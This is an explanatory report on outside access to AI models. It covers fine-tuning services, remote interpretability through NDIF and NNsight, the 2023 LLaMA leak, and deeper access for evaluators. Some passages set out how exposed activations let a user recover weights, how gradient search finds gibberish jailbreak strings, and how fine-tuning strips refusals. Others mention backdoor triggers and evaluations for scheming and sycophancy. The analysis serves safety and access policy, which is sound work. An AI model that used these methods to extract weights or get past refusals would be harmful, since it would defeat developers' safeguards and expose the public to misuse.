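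By May 2026, customers could train only o4-mini and versions of GPT-4.1, according to a customer in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. GPT-4.1 was then more than a year old. On 7 May OpenAI told developers that it was phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, the kind that customers set up themselves. The table lists the stages of the phase-out and the dates on which OpenAI retires the underlying models.

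| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, and of two older models |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all their fine-tuned versions |

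OpenAI had said that fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models. Some customers took this to mean a long transition, and one in the forum thread expected six months' notice for GPT-4.1. But OpenAI announced on 14 October that GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, so a customer who fine-tunes it on the last possible day will be able to use the result for about a week. In its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. The announcement doesn't give a reason for the shorter period.

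OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Customers won't be able to fine-tune it, because OpenAI is not adding any models to the service during the wind-down (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). They can take their training examples to another provider, but they don't have the trained weights.

### OpenAI's reasons

In an email to developers that Sawers quotes, OpenAI gave three related reasons for the decision: newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, prompting is now cheaper and faster, and OpenAI sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety, so the wind-down is not evidence that OpenAI found write access too dangerous to sell.

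The reasons are plausible. In 2023, OpenAI advertised better instruction-following and reliable output formats as two of the main uses of fine-tuning, and better models reduce the need for it in both cases. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, similarly wrote in a post quoted in Sawers' article that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. But demand was also bound to fall while GPT-4.1 was the newest model that customers could fine-tune, since they had to choose between a fine-tuned old model and a newer one without fine-tuning.

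Some customers suspect that OpenAI wants to save money or free up processors. Others say prompting isn't good enough for what they do. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who had trained GPT-4.1 to play a character wrote that prompts and retrieved documents could not give the character a consistent personality.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning of closed models. Sawers mentions Google's Gemini, through Google's cloud, and Anthropic's Claude, through Amazon's. In February 2026 Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data to Azure, where it planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027. It said fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 would keep running for a year after training on that model ended. How long a customer can use a fine-tuned model may therefore depend on which company hosts it.

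### Tinker: training open-weight models on rented computers

Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in February 2025, launched a training service called Tinker that October. In December it ended the waiting list and let anyone sign up. Tinker's first users were mostly AI researchers who knew how to train models but didn't want to run their own processors, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

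Tinker began with 14 open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and has since added more than 20. The largest have about a trillion weights. The additions include OpenAI's open-weight family, GPT-OSS. People will therefore still be able to fine-tune an OpenAI model after January, though not a commercial one.

OpenAI's customers submit a file and wait for the result. Tinker's users write the training program themselves, run it on an ordinary computer and call four main functions, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* describes:

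- **forward_backward** takes the user's data and a formula for the penalty, runs the model, and computes the gradients.
- **optim_step** uses the gradients to update the weights.
- **sample** generates text from the model as it stands.
- **save_state** stores the current state of the training, so that the user can return to it.

Users can call these functions in any order, so they can invent their own training methods. One example is self-distillation fine-tuning, from researchers at MIT, in which the model learns from its own replies, guided by expert demonstrations. Thinking Machines reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at using software tools from 42.9 to 63.2 per cent, and that the MIT method raised it to 70.6 per cent.

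Tinker trains adapters rather than the full set of weights, and users choose the rank. An example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook* uses a rank of 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of that rank would have 262,144 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many as the matrix itself. Thinking Machines believes adapters do as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, though it sells the service and so is not a neutral judge.

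Users can also download the weights they have trained and run the model elsewhere. Unlike OpenAI's customers, they don't have to retrain when Tinker drops a base model. They can also use the model where Thinking Machines can't monitor it or switch it off. Allowing downloads gives away little that wasn't already public, because anyone can download most of the base models and fine-tune them on their own hardware. Thinking Machines mainly sells the use of its processors and the software that runs them.

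This changes when the base model's weights are not public. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with its weights (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Later that month, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* noted that nobody can reverse such a release and proposed releasing models in stages.

Thinking Machines applied this to Inkling 2 Small, which it announced in November. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, customers could at first use the model only through Tinker, and the company planned to publish the weights a week later, once outsiders had finished testing the model's safety. During that first stage, a downloaded adapter would have been useless on its own, because it contains only the changes to the model.

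## Running experiments on a model's internals from a distance

Tinker lets users train a model on somebody else's computers, but researchers studying how a model reaches its answers need to read and change its activations while it runs. Sastry suggested that they could submit analysis jobs, as researchers do with health records. The closest working system is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service from Northeastern University in Boston that researchers use through a software package called NNsight. The US National Science Foundation awarded the university $9 million for the project, according to *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* from NCSA, the supercomputing centre in Illinois that provides the processors.

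Researchers could download the open-weight models that NDIF hosts and study them on their own, but few can afford to run the largest ones. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, looked at 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released model was 2.7 times the size of the median model that researchers studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times the size.

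### From experiment to result

The researcher first downloads a "meta" version of the model, which contains the names and shapes of its parts but no weights. They then write the experiment in Python, as if the model were on their own laptop. They might copy a vector at one block and replace a vector at another. At this stage NNsight only records the operations, and how each depends on the others, in what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph.

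The graph connects to the model through "getters", which carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and "setters", which carry results back into the model. An edit can't affect the value it was computed from. For example, an experiment can use the output of block 5 to change block 10, but not the reverse, because block 5 has already finished when block 10 runs.

NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where the chosen model is already in memory. The server runs the model on the researcher's prompts and carries out the requested operations at the points where the graph connects to the model. A very large model is spread over several processors, so the software gathers the pieces of a vector, applies the operations and splits the vector up again. The server then returns only the values that the researcher marked with a "save" instruction.

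NNsight has since changed, and by January 2026 it was sending the researcher's code to the server. Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) then switched it from sending compiled code to sending source code, so researchers no longer needed the same version of Python as the server. The procedure is otherwise similar for the user, who sees the job's status while waiting and receives the saved values when the job finishes.

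### Turning Paris into Rome

One of the examples from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues uses Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 blocks, and two prompts: "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". Left alone, the model continues the first with "Paris". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run both prompts through the first six blocks.
2. Read the vector for the last token of "Colosseum".
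3. Write it over the vector for the last token of "Louvre" in the other prompt.
4. Let the remaining blocks run and see which token comes next.

The model now continues the Louvre prompt with "Rome". Researchers call this technique activation patching. The result suggests that after six blocks the vector for the museum's name still determines the city, and that the vectors for the words after it don't yet contain enough information about the Louvre to keep the answer at "Paris". A single pair of prompts is weak evidence, so a researcher would repeat the test with other landmarks, and at every block and token, to find out where the model stores the information and when that information moves.

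In another example, the experimenter sets three numbers in the middle of the same model to 10, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie".

Users can also compute gradients, or train an adapter on the server and download it. This is close to what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

### Speed, sharing and present status

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same software directly on a powerful computer. Each experiment patched activations in a batch of 32 prompts.

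| Model | Loading: own computer | Loading: NDIF | One experiment: own computer | One experiment: NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.33 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 1.99 seconds | 2.37 seconds |

Using NDIF saves time at the start compared with running a model on one's own computer, because the model is already loaded, but each experiment takes slightly longer because data has to travel over the network. With the 70B model, these delays cancel out the initial time saved after about 114 experiments. The main benefit is therefore that researchers don't need their own computer capable of running the model.

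NDIF can offer this free because many people share one copy of each model. Each user's edits apply only to that user's run. But in tests with one to 100 users, the server processed requests one after another, and the median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

An older system, Petals, spreads a model over volunteers' computers. Petals users who want to edit an activation have to download it, change it and send it back. Petals was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary text generation but much slower at patching.

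According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the service has one machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors and six machines with four older A40s each. It lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means the server loads the larger two only on request. The eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. At two bytes per weight, the 405B model takes up 810 gigabytes, and the remaining 318 are too few for R1's 671 billion weights.

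In September 2025, NDIF recruited users to test swapping models in and out on demand (NDIF, 2025). It now offers this generally, including for checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, though anyone may run NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF's *The Fabric* also describes a browser version for people who don't program. NNsight is still in active development, and its official download page, PyPI's *nnsight*, has a version from 23 November 2026. NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used its tools.

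### What researchers said they needed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF partly in response to *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), a study of what access safety researchers need. Bucknall and Trager collected safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller laboratories, then added papers that cited those. They sorted the resulting 66 papers by subject and by how the researchers had got access to the model.

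| Subject | Own organisation's model | API | Open model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as intended) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (testing abilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unusual inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the alignment or interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Many of the papers used in-house models, partly because the search began with companies that have such models. Only one of the 18 papers from academics used an in-house model.

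Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said access affected which projects they took on. One had dropped whole projects for lack of access. Seven of the 12 mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, such as keeping track of what x and y stand for in a conversation. Researchers can't find the mechanism behind such an ability by studying a small model that lacks it.

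Eight people complained about missing information. In one published case, a writer attributed a model's odd behaviour to a kind of training that uses human feedback, then learned that the model had never been trained that way. Evaluators were more content because they mostly study replies and could do plenty of useful work with text alone.

Interpretability researchers wanted the most access, and one said that "you'd need everything". They disagreed about whether a service could hide the numerical values inside a model. One thought that some experiments could locate information in a model without showing any activations, as the Louvre test does if the server returns only the word "Rome". Another objected that any such service would reveal the number and sizes of the model's parts. This is true of NDIF, because the meta version lists them all.

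Bucknall and Trager recommended a special API for researchers that would offer more information about each model, log-probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. They left out reading and editing internals, because these were sensitive and the methods that used them were immature. The proposal therefore gave the least access to interpretability researchers, even though they needed more than anyone else. This was a reasonable compromise in 2023, when one interviewee thought no interpretability technique was practical on the largest models. NDIF has since made experiments on internals possible for a model with 405 billion weights. Commercial APIs have moved away from some of the recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service.

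### Closed models

NDIF shows that remote experiments work, but not whether a developer would allow them on a model with secret weights. Meta had already published Llama's weights, so it loses nothing when outsiders save the model's activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of closed models a key limitation. They urge companies to adopt the system, arguing that companies could keep their weights secret while using it.

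AI companies could build the technology to let outside researchers experiment on their models' internals remotely. Anthropic built a system of this kind, Garçon, so its own staff could inspect and alter large models remotely. Garçon runs whatever code the researcher writes, which makes it unsafe for several people to share one copy of a model. That is tolerable among colleagues, but a service for outsiders would need stricter controls. According to NDIF's website, the ordinary services for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer only black-box access.

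For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, in which it had strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept. The edited model brought up the bridge constantly. Anthropic chose the edit, and users saw only text. That December, the interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, an API that let customers strengthen or weaken features themselves, but in Meta's open-weight Llama models.

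A closed developer could sell controls of this kind without returning any activations. Bucknall and Trager note more generally that a researcher can learn from changing part of a model without seeing its original values. But someone has to find and label the features first, and customers could adjust only those the developer chose to offer.

### How much data would leave

Suppose a developer let outsiders save activations from a secret model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. That model has 126 blocks and a width of 16,384, according to the cloud company Vultr's guide *Llama 3.1 405B*. At two bytes per number, the block outputs for one token take up 126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes, or about 4.1 megabytes, while the token itself fits into three bytes.

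The weights take up about 810 gigabytes. A user who saved every block's output would receive that much data after about 196,000 tokens. The model accepts up to 128,000 tokens at a time, so two long prompts would be enough.

A user who receives 810 gigabytes of activations has not received the weights. Sending the same prompt repeatedly would only return the same activations. Even with varied prompts, the user would have to work backwards to the weights from the results of calculations that use them. Each block's output combines the effects of several matrices with nonlinear operations between them.

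How hard it is to recover a model's weights depends on which values the user can see. In the four-token model, suppose the user can see the last activation vector, h, as well as the logits. Token C's logit is 3 when h = (1, 2) and 1 when h = (2, −1). If C's row in the output matrix is (p, q), then p + 2q = 3 and 2p − q = 1, so p = 1 and q = 1, which is C's actual row. Carlini and colleagues saw only outputs, so they could recover such a matrix only up to a linear transformation.

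A user can recover the weights of any plain matrix multiplication if they can see both its input and output vectors, and NNsight gives access to both. For a matrix with 16,384 columns, the user needs 16,384 independent input vectors, which a text of about 12,000 words might provide. The recovered weights are approximate because of rounding, and the user can't learn how the matrix acts on directions that the inputs don't cover.

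Write access makes it even easier to recover the output matrix, because the user can read all eight weights from two edits without solving any equations. If the user replaces h with (1, 0), the four logits are 1, 0, 1 and −1, which is the first column of the matrix. Replacing h with (0, 1) gives the second column, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0.

Bucknall and Trager warned that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights without much difficulty. They did not test this, but the arithmetic supports it, at least where a service exposes the input and output of every matrix. The choice of which activations to expose matters, because a service that returned only the outputs of whole blocks would be much harder to exploit.

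### Limits on output

To steal an exact copy of a model, a thief still has to extract at least roughly as much data as the weights contain. No method can fit 810 gigabytes of weights that don't compress well into a few megabytes of results. A less precise copy, at half a byte per weight, would need about 200 gigabytes.

A developer could therefore limit how much data each user can download. At one gigabyte a month, one account would need more than 67 years to copy the weights exactly. But a thousand accounts could do it in a month, and Anthropic has accused distillers of opening about 24,000 accounts, so the limit would work only if the developer knew who was behind each one.

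Many experiments would fit easily. The published Louvre example returns all the model's logits, which take up several megabytes, but the researcher could have the server return only the most likely token. Researchers who want to look through raw activations for something unexpected would have more difficulty, because a gigabyte holds the block outputs for only 242 tokens.

The limit also wouldn't protect individual parts of the model. A square matrix with 16,384 rows and columns takes up 537 megabytes, so a patient user could collect one each month. The limit wouldn't prevent misuse either. If somebody found an edit that stopped the model from refusing dangerous requests, the harmful result would be a page of text, which is small enough to fit within the limit. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that transparency may help people exploit a model's weaknesses.

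### Reviewing the jobs

A developer could also check each job before running it. OpenMined, which makes software for analysing data that its owner won't hand over, has a system for this. In the example from its *Jobs API (.jobs)*, a researcher submits a short function that adds up private data, and the system turns it into a request for permission to run. Bucknall and Trager describe OpenMined's proposal for applying the idea to AI, in which an auditor writes and tests the code on a mock version of the model and the developer then runs it on the real one.

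A reviewer would catch a job that saved the weights or returned far more than its stated purpose required, but would be less reliable when a job could serve two purposes. For example, one of the sample programs from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues trains a matrix on the server to predict the second block's output from the first block's, then returns the matrix. This is ordinary research, but the matrix is also a crude imitation of the second block, and a reviewer can't tell from the code whether the researcher wants to study the model or copy part of it.

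Human review would also slow researchers down, because the results of each experiment determine what they try next. Testing every combination of 32 blocks and ten tokens takes 320 runs of about a second each. Automatic checks could be fast enough if jobs consisted of a limited set of known operations, as in NNsight's original graphs. They would be harder to apply to source code, which is more flexible.

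Approval also gives little protection if the server doesn't confine the code. In OpenMined's PySyft, versions 0.9.5 and earlier, a user with few privileges could submit a function that, once approved, ran arbitrary Python on the server, according to Vulners' *GHSA-CFPG-C974-JFHQ PySyft server-side arbitrary Python execution after code approval*. If the server held a secret model, such code might have been able to copy the weight file, regardless of any rule about activations.

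### Secure enclaves

Remote jobs also require researchers to trust the developer, who could read their code and test questions, or run a different model from the one promised. A secure enclave can reduce this problem. It is a protected area of a processor whose memory stays encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't normally read it. The processor can also produce a signed record of the program inside the enclave, which both sides can compare with the program they agreed on.

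The developer would send encrypted weights to the enclave, and the researcher would send encrypted tests. Each would release the key to their own material only after checking the record. The enclave would then run the experiment and release the agreed results without revealing the weights to the researcher or the tests to the developer.

Sastry's commentary, published by Stanford CRFM, suggested that the most isolated part of a system might run on the user's own hardware instead of the developer's. That would expose the developer to flaws in the processor's protection, and an attacker with physical access to the machine would have more time to look for them.

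An enclave also can't verify that the agreed program is safe. If the developer approves a job that multiplies a secret matrix by the vector (1, 0) and returns the result, the enclave will release the matrix's first column.

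## Weights for approved researchers: Meta's LLaMA in 2023

NDIF can host Llama 3.1 because Meta published its weights. Meta announced the first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, but planned to give the files only to people it approved. There were four language models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Academics, staff of industrial research laboratories, and people at government and civil society organisations could apply, and Meta would decide case by case.

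Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few researchers had full access to large models, which was holding back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. Most laboratories also couldn't afford to run such models, so Meta trained fairly small ones on a lot of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, though GPT-3 was more than 13 times as large.

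Recipients had to accept Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which limited them to non-commercial research and prohibited military use, surveillance and biometric processing. They could not transfer the licence, and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice. But no clause required recipients to delete their copies when it ended.

### The leak and the takedowns

On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the models by BitTorrent. With BitTorrent, people download pieces of a file from each other's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official files and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

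Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak came from and said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The torrent may not have been the only unofficial source. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn and helped distribute the model, said the copy came from Facebook, not 4chan. The Decoder reported that Reddit users claimed Meta had approved applicants without much questioning.

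Meta defended its approach to Vice as a balance between responsibility and openness. It had already begun asking websites to remove the files, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. On 20 March it sent GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a copyright complaint about Presser's download page. GitHub applied the complaint to that page and all the copies other users had made of it, 403 in total, according to its note on Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). This made the model harder to find but did not affect the torrent or the copies of the model people already had.

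### The senators' letter

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they accepted that full access to a model allows research that is harder to do on closed systems. But they complained that Meta should have expected the model to spread and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of that risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own computers instead.

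The senators were right that Meta could have foreseen the leak. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked in August 2022, before their planned release. In May 2022, Liang and colleagues had warned that even a release aimed at researchers could let someone obtain a model and use it without the necessary safeguards.

Their criticism of the model's behavior is less convincing. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. But Meta had not trained LLaMA to hold conversations or refuse requests. Refusal training would have discouraged casual misuse, but anyone with the weights and some skill could have removed it with further training.

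Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

### What people can do with the weights

A person with the weights can do everything that the services in the earlier sections offer, without asking anyone. They can also do things that hosted services rarely or never allow:

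- **Work in private.** A hospital could run the model on patients' notes without sending them to another company. A fraudster gets the same privacy.
- **Keep the model unchanged.** Nobody can update or retire their copy.
- **Rebuild it.** They can remove blocks, combine the weights with those of another model, or store each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the smallest LLaMA takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.
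- **Pass it on.** At two bytes per weight, all four models take up about 236 gigabytes, which fit on a cheap portable drive.

Remote experiments like those NDIF runs meet many of the same research needs, but they let the host see and stop the jobs.

Meta can't log what people do with their own copies, because running a model only requires reading the file and doing arithmetic. The four-token model's output matrix is eight numbers. Anyone with a written copy of them can calculate C's logit for a given h by hand without the developer knowing. If the developer later changes C's row from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the written copy still has the old row. Meta could have supplied software that reported each use, but recipients could have run the same weights with other software, much as people replaced the code missing from DialoGPT.

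For the same reason, Meta cannot withdraw the model. If it ends a licence, the recipient loses permission to use the model but can still run it. Meta could sue a recipient who did so, but it would first have to find out who had a copy.

### Trust without a limit on copying

Meta had technical control over access to LLaMA's weights only until a recipient downloaded them. After that, the arrangement depended on every recipient keeping the files private and on nobody stealing them from a recipient's computer. An API provider can close the account of a customer who misuses it, but a single leak of LLaMA's weights gave everyone permanent access, including people Meta had rejected.

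Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, classify the case as "accidental exposure" and blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. The label is a little misleading, since the leak did not require a technical fault. Meta did not mean the public to have the model, but it sent out the files on purpose, and whoever posted the torrent presumably did so on purpose too.

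Meta could have made small, harmless changes to the weights it sent each recipient, so that it could trace a leaked copy. This might have deterred some people from leaking the weights, but it would not have undone a leak.

### OPT-175B, the year before

Meta had already tried this kind of release with OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3 that it announced in May 2022. The licence was also non-commercial, and the same kinds of people could apply for access. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced that anyone could download smaller versions with up to 30 billion weights, and a 66-billion-weight version followed later that month.

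By late July, more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for the largest model, and Meta had approved 668 organisations and individuals in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. Meta (2022) gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, a university or research laboratory email address, and a detailed plan. Staff checked every request by hand before sending a download link. Recipients planned to use the model for work including protein design, content moderation and translation between languages with little available text.

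No leak of OPT-175B seems to have become public. Meta's screening may have helped, but there was also less reason to leak it. OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and Meta ran it on 16 Nvidia V100 processors. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA takes up 26 gigabytes and runs on a single A100, which people could rent for a few dollars an hour. Hobbyists who wanted an OPT model could already download one of the smaller versions legally.

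Luck may have played a part too. Suppose each of the 668 recipients had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the files, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks them is 0.999 to the power of 668, or about 51 per cent. With ten recipients, it would be 99 per cent. So a release to hundreds of recipients can easily fail even if they are very reliable on average.

### Research and misuse after the leak

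Researchers quickly built chatbots on LLaMA. A Stanford team made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA on replies from an OpenAI model. Another team made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Both projects showed that a small team could turn Meta's raw model into something like a commercial assistant.

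Alpaca is poor evidence that the leak was beneficial, because Stanford got the weights through Meta's approval process, as VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* noted. The leak mainly helped people who would not have qualified or did not want to wait. Presser hoped they would adapt the model for their own purposes, for example by training it on their emails to answer questions about their schedules.

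Some people expected the leak to cause serious harm. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University were sceptical. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they pointed out that only slightly weaker models had been public for years with no documented case of malicious use outside research. They argued that the main obstacle for spammers is finding people who will fall for a scam, not the cost of writing messages. They proposed that if reports of malicious use were still absent after the next few months, people should reconsider how large the risk was.

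Three months later, the senators cited two examples involving LLaMA. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford had taken Alpaca offline after it gave false and troubling answers, though the headline the senators cited also gave rising costs as a reason. The Tinder use is mild, and Alpaca was a research demonstration that went badly. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023, is more serious, but Hurel and colleagues report that its maker built it on GPT-J, which had been freely available before LLaMA. This suggests that criminals use downloadable models but did not need the leaked one.

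Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed test is weaker than it looks, because no company had logs of what people did with LLaMA. Anthropic discovered the fraudulent dating apps described earlier because the messages passed through its servers. If the studio had run LLaMA on its own computers, its victims would have seen similar messages, and probably nobody could have identified the model. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that malicious use had gone unreported, since the press had covered so many cases of cheating students and automated spam. But teachers and editors can often spot cheating and spam, whereas a scam works only if the victim doesn't notice it.

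### A failed safeguard or a fortunate leak?

The arrangement clearly failed as a safeguard. Meta had said that the licence and approval process were there to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but they kept the model from the general public for about a week. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would damage trust between companies and researchers and make people less willing to share models.

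Those who welcomed the leak could reply that the documented harm was slight and that many more people could now study and improve a good model. Di Ferrante thought open systems did more good than harm because they kept a few companies from controlling the technology. Meta also went against Biderman's prediction by releasing Llama 2 to the public, including for commercial use, on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* let people pass on the weights if they included the licence. By March 2025, people had downloaded Llama models a billion times, according to Zuckerberg in PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*.

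The release of Llama 2 makes the leak look less important, whether as a harm or a benefit. From July, anyone could legally get a model as good as the leaked one, so the leak brought public access forward by about four and a half months. Its effects would be larger if it helped persuade Meta to release Llama 2 openly, but that is speculation.

The argument from low harm also depends on how capable LLaMA was. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would have leaked in the same way, and Meta could not have reversed the leak any more easily. The outcome is therefore some evidence that publishing a model like LLaMA was tolerable, but not that a developer can safely send dangerous weights to a large group of approved people.

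### How Meta offers its models in late 2026

Meta no longer relies on approving individual researchers for its main releases. It sells access to its strongest models and publishes the weights of others.

| Model | Released | How outsiders get it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Meta's own products at first |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Weights open to anyone |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | API |
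| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | Subscription to Meta's coding tool, with no public API |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Weights open to anyone, with limits on commercial hosting |

Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes* (2026) reported that Meta made Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, by distilling Muse Spark. The public therefore got some of the larger model's abilities two months before Meta opened a version of the model itself.

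Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, more than 12 times as many as the largest LLaMA. Meta gave it extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and run them on their own, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026). Companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement to sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Meta has a better chance of enforcing this rule than the research-only rule of 2023, because a company selling access has to advertise it.

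## Deeper access for outside evaluators

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still let a few outsiders test a model more thoroughly than its customers can. These evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. They also check whether the model's safeguards hold and whether it behaves deceptively. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. METR, an independent organisation, measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research, also independent, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

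Evaluators of closed models have mostly worked with text. Casper and colleagues argue that text-only access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, because such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts and gets no dangerous reply, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit applies only to prompts like the ones the tester tried.

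### What text-only tests miss

Some failures appear only with very unusual prompts. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to misbehave whenever it receives a particular sequence of three tokens, a flaw called a backdoor. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion such sequences, and trying 1,000 of them a second would take about 32,000 years.

A tester with access to a model's gradients can use them to guide the search for prompts that make the model misbehave. The tester adds a string of arbitrary tokens to a dangerous question and uses the gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of a helpful answer. They try the most promising replacements, keep the best one and repeat. The finished string often looks like gibberish, so a person writing prompts by hand would be unlikely to think of it.

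Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient-based search. Researchers found the attack strings on open-weight models and then tried them on the closed ones. This example only partly supports the case for deeper access, since nobody needed the closed models' gradients. But a tester who relies on strings found on another model can't know whether searching the closed model directly would have found something worse.

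The argument for fine-tuning access is stronger. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can leave the underlying knowledge in place. An evaluator who gets only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, but fine-tuning lets them remove the refusals and test what the model knows. This matters most if customers will also be able to fine-tune the model, or if its weights might leak. A simpler option is for the developer to supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

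Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views, to show what activations can add. An auditor might want to know whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently. With text alone, the auditor can only compare replies, but access to activations also lets them train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal vectors. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't act on them.

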